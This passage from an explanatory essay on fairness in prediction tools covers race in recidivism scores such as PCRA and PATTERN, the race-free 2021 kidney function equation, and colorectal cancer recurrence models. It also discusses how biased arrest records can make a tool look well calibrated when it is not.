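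Omitting race does not always produce the same error. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's matched sample, Black and white people with the same PCRA score had nearly the same chance of any rearrest. For violent rearrest, the tool slightly overstated white people's risk. Among those rated moderate risk, 14% of white people and 16% of Black people were rearrested for violence.

Whether a tool counts as biased also depends on the definition of fairness. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tested models trained on National Institute of Justice data. The models showed significant bias against Black people under several definitions, but no bias, or bias against white people, under others.

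### Changing everyone's weights

PATTERN's reviewers have tried to improve calibration without giving people of different races different scores for the same record. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, choose new weights β for the items by minimising

prediction error + λF(β).

F measures how much the relationship between score and rearrest differs by race, and λ sets how much this difference matters relative to accuracy. The method needs data on race to choose the weights, but the score is still a weighted sum of the items, with the same weights for everyone.

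On its own, the method could assign a lower risk score to a more serious criminal history if this improved calibration. Hester and colleagues therefore require the score to rise with criminal history and fall with participation in rehabilitation programmes.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Overall it fell from 0.78 to 0.77. For Black people it fell from 0.75 to 0.74, for white people from 0.80 to 0.79 and for Hispanic people from 0.77 to 0.75. This is a small price for better calibration. (Hester and colleagues add that perfect calibration would mean predicting the average rearrest rate for everyone. That would not meet their own definition, because Black and white men with this same score would still reoffend at different rates, 50.0% and 43.2% in the 2024 review.)

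The result supports the compromise in which a regulator uses race for research but leaves it out of the official metric. Hester and colleagues changed a prediction tool rather than a metric, but a regulator could use the same kind of analysis to set how much each item adds to the distance between two people.

### The 2021 kidney function equation

Medicine offers a case in which researchers deliberately removed race from a formula and kept age and sex. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A high level suggests poor filtering, but the level also depends on how much muscle a person has. The standard equation from 2009 used age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) replaced it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. GFR, the glomerular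 filtration rate, is the amount of blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The new estimate is

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female).

S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. For women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241, and for men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302.

Take two men aged 50, one Black and one white, who both have a creatinine level of 1.5. Since 1.5/0.9 is about 1.67, the new equation gives both of them

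142 × 1.67^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 ≈ 56.

The 2009 equation gave the white man 54 and the Black man 62. The new equation puts the Black man below 60, and a result that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. For a woman of 50 with the same creatinine level, it gives 42.

Inker and colleagues compared the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function in people whose data they had not used to develop the equations. These are the median errors:

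| Equation | Black patients | Non-Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the race multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, developed without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race from the old equation increased the error only for Black patients. A new equation developed without race split the error between Black and non-Black patients, but the difference between the two groups' errors barely changed. It was 7.6 for the old equation without race and 7.5 for the new one, compared with 3.2 for the old equation with race. For every equation, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.

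Which error is worse depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can get a Black patient treated or placed on the transplant list earlier, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce the dose.

The new equation was not designed with a similarity metric, but in terms of individual fairness, it gives the same result to any two people who differ only in race. The errors in the table show how much accuracy it lost by doing so. Age and sex also do more than add a fixed distance between people. Sex affects how to interpret a creatinine level, just as race would affect how to interpret an arrest in the metric that halves Black defendants' arrests. Because both sex and race can improve the interpretation of creatinine, keeping sex for this reason while removing race requires an argument about race itself.

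Inker and colleagues also found that equations without race were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups when they combined creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood. The corresponding step for a risk tool would be to find a measure of past behaviour that depends less on policing than arrests do.

### Cancer recurrence

Omitting race can also make predictions worse for a minority. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors*. They used the records of 4,230 patients in a large health system in Southern California to build models with and without race and ethnicity. The false-negative rate is the share of patients whose cancer returned although the model had rated them low risk:

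| Model | Hispanic patients | Non-Hispanic white patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without race and ethnicity | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| With race and ethnicity | 9.2% | 7.9% |

Including race and ethnicity nearly closed the gap, but mostly by making the model miss more white patients. The miss rate for Hispanic patients fell by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (6.0% to 18.6% without race and ethnicity, and 3.9% to 14.9% with them). The model with race and ethnicity also did better on some other measures, including calibration. More complex models that let the effect of each clinical factor vary by race did not make the predictions fairer, probably because the minority groups were too small.

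In this study, a metric that assigned distance zero to patients who differ only in race would have ruled out the model with the smaller gap in missed recurrences. In the New York bail data, Yang and Dobbie found that leaving out race had almost no effect on accuracy. A regulator can't infer the effects of a race-blind metric on one task from its effects on another.

### When the records and the outcome share a bias

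Doctors can measure kidney function directly, but the designer of a risk tool usually knows only whom the police arrested again. A tool that predicts arrests accurately may still estimate people's behavior unfairly, and a calibration test may not reveal this.

Suppose police make an arrest for 10% of white people's offences and 20% of Black people's. A white man with ten arrests has committed about 100 offences, and a Black man with ten arrests about 50. If each commits a tenth as many offences after release, the white man commits ten and the Black man five. On average, police will arrest each of them once. A tool that gives both men the same score predicts their average number of arrests correctly, although the white man commits twice as many offences.

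Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the charge that the PCRA's results are only "bias predicting bias". They rely mainly on arrests for violence, where police have less discretion than with drug or public order offences, and cite surveys in which victims' descriptions of robbers roughly match the racial makeup of arrests. They also point out that the PCRA's other items improve predictions even after accounting for criminal history, and that similar tools predict offences people report themselves. These are good reasons to think that risk scores track real behaviour, but they don't show that an arrest represents the same amount of offending for both races, especially for minor crimes, which are included in predictions of any rearrest.

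The example also suggests a possible reason why PATTERN overstates Black men's general risk. If the police arrest Black people for 20% of their offences before prison but only 15% after release, the Black man can expect 0.75 new arrests while the white man still expects one, so the same record predicts fewer arrests for the Black man. The National Institute of Justice review mentions changes in arrest rates over time as a possible influence, but notes that they can't fully explain the results for Black women, because the error was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

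Biased records can also reinforce themselves. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes tests in which predictive policing systems created feedback loops even when they started from random crime data. The systems sent more police to places with a recorded crime, the police found more crime there, and the new records seemed to confirm the prediction.

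The National Institute of Justice acknowledges concerns about bias in both criminal history and rearrest data. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction that might replace rearrest as the outcome. Using reconviction would exclude arrests that prosecutors drop or courts reject, but it would not correct for offences that police never detect, which in the example are 90% of white people's offences and 80% of Black people's.

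If a designer used rearrest data to set the metric's weight on arrests, the metric would put the two men in the example at distance zero, and the data would make this seem correct. Self-reports or victim surveys could reveal the mistake. The weights on age and sex need the same check, because police may also treat young people or men differently for the same conduct.
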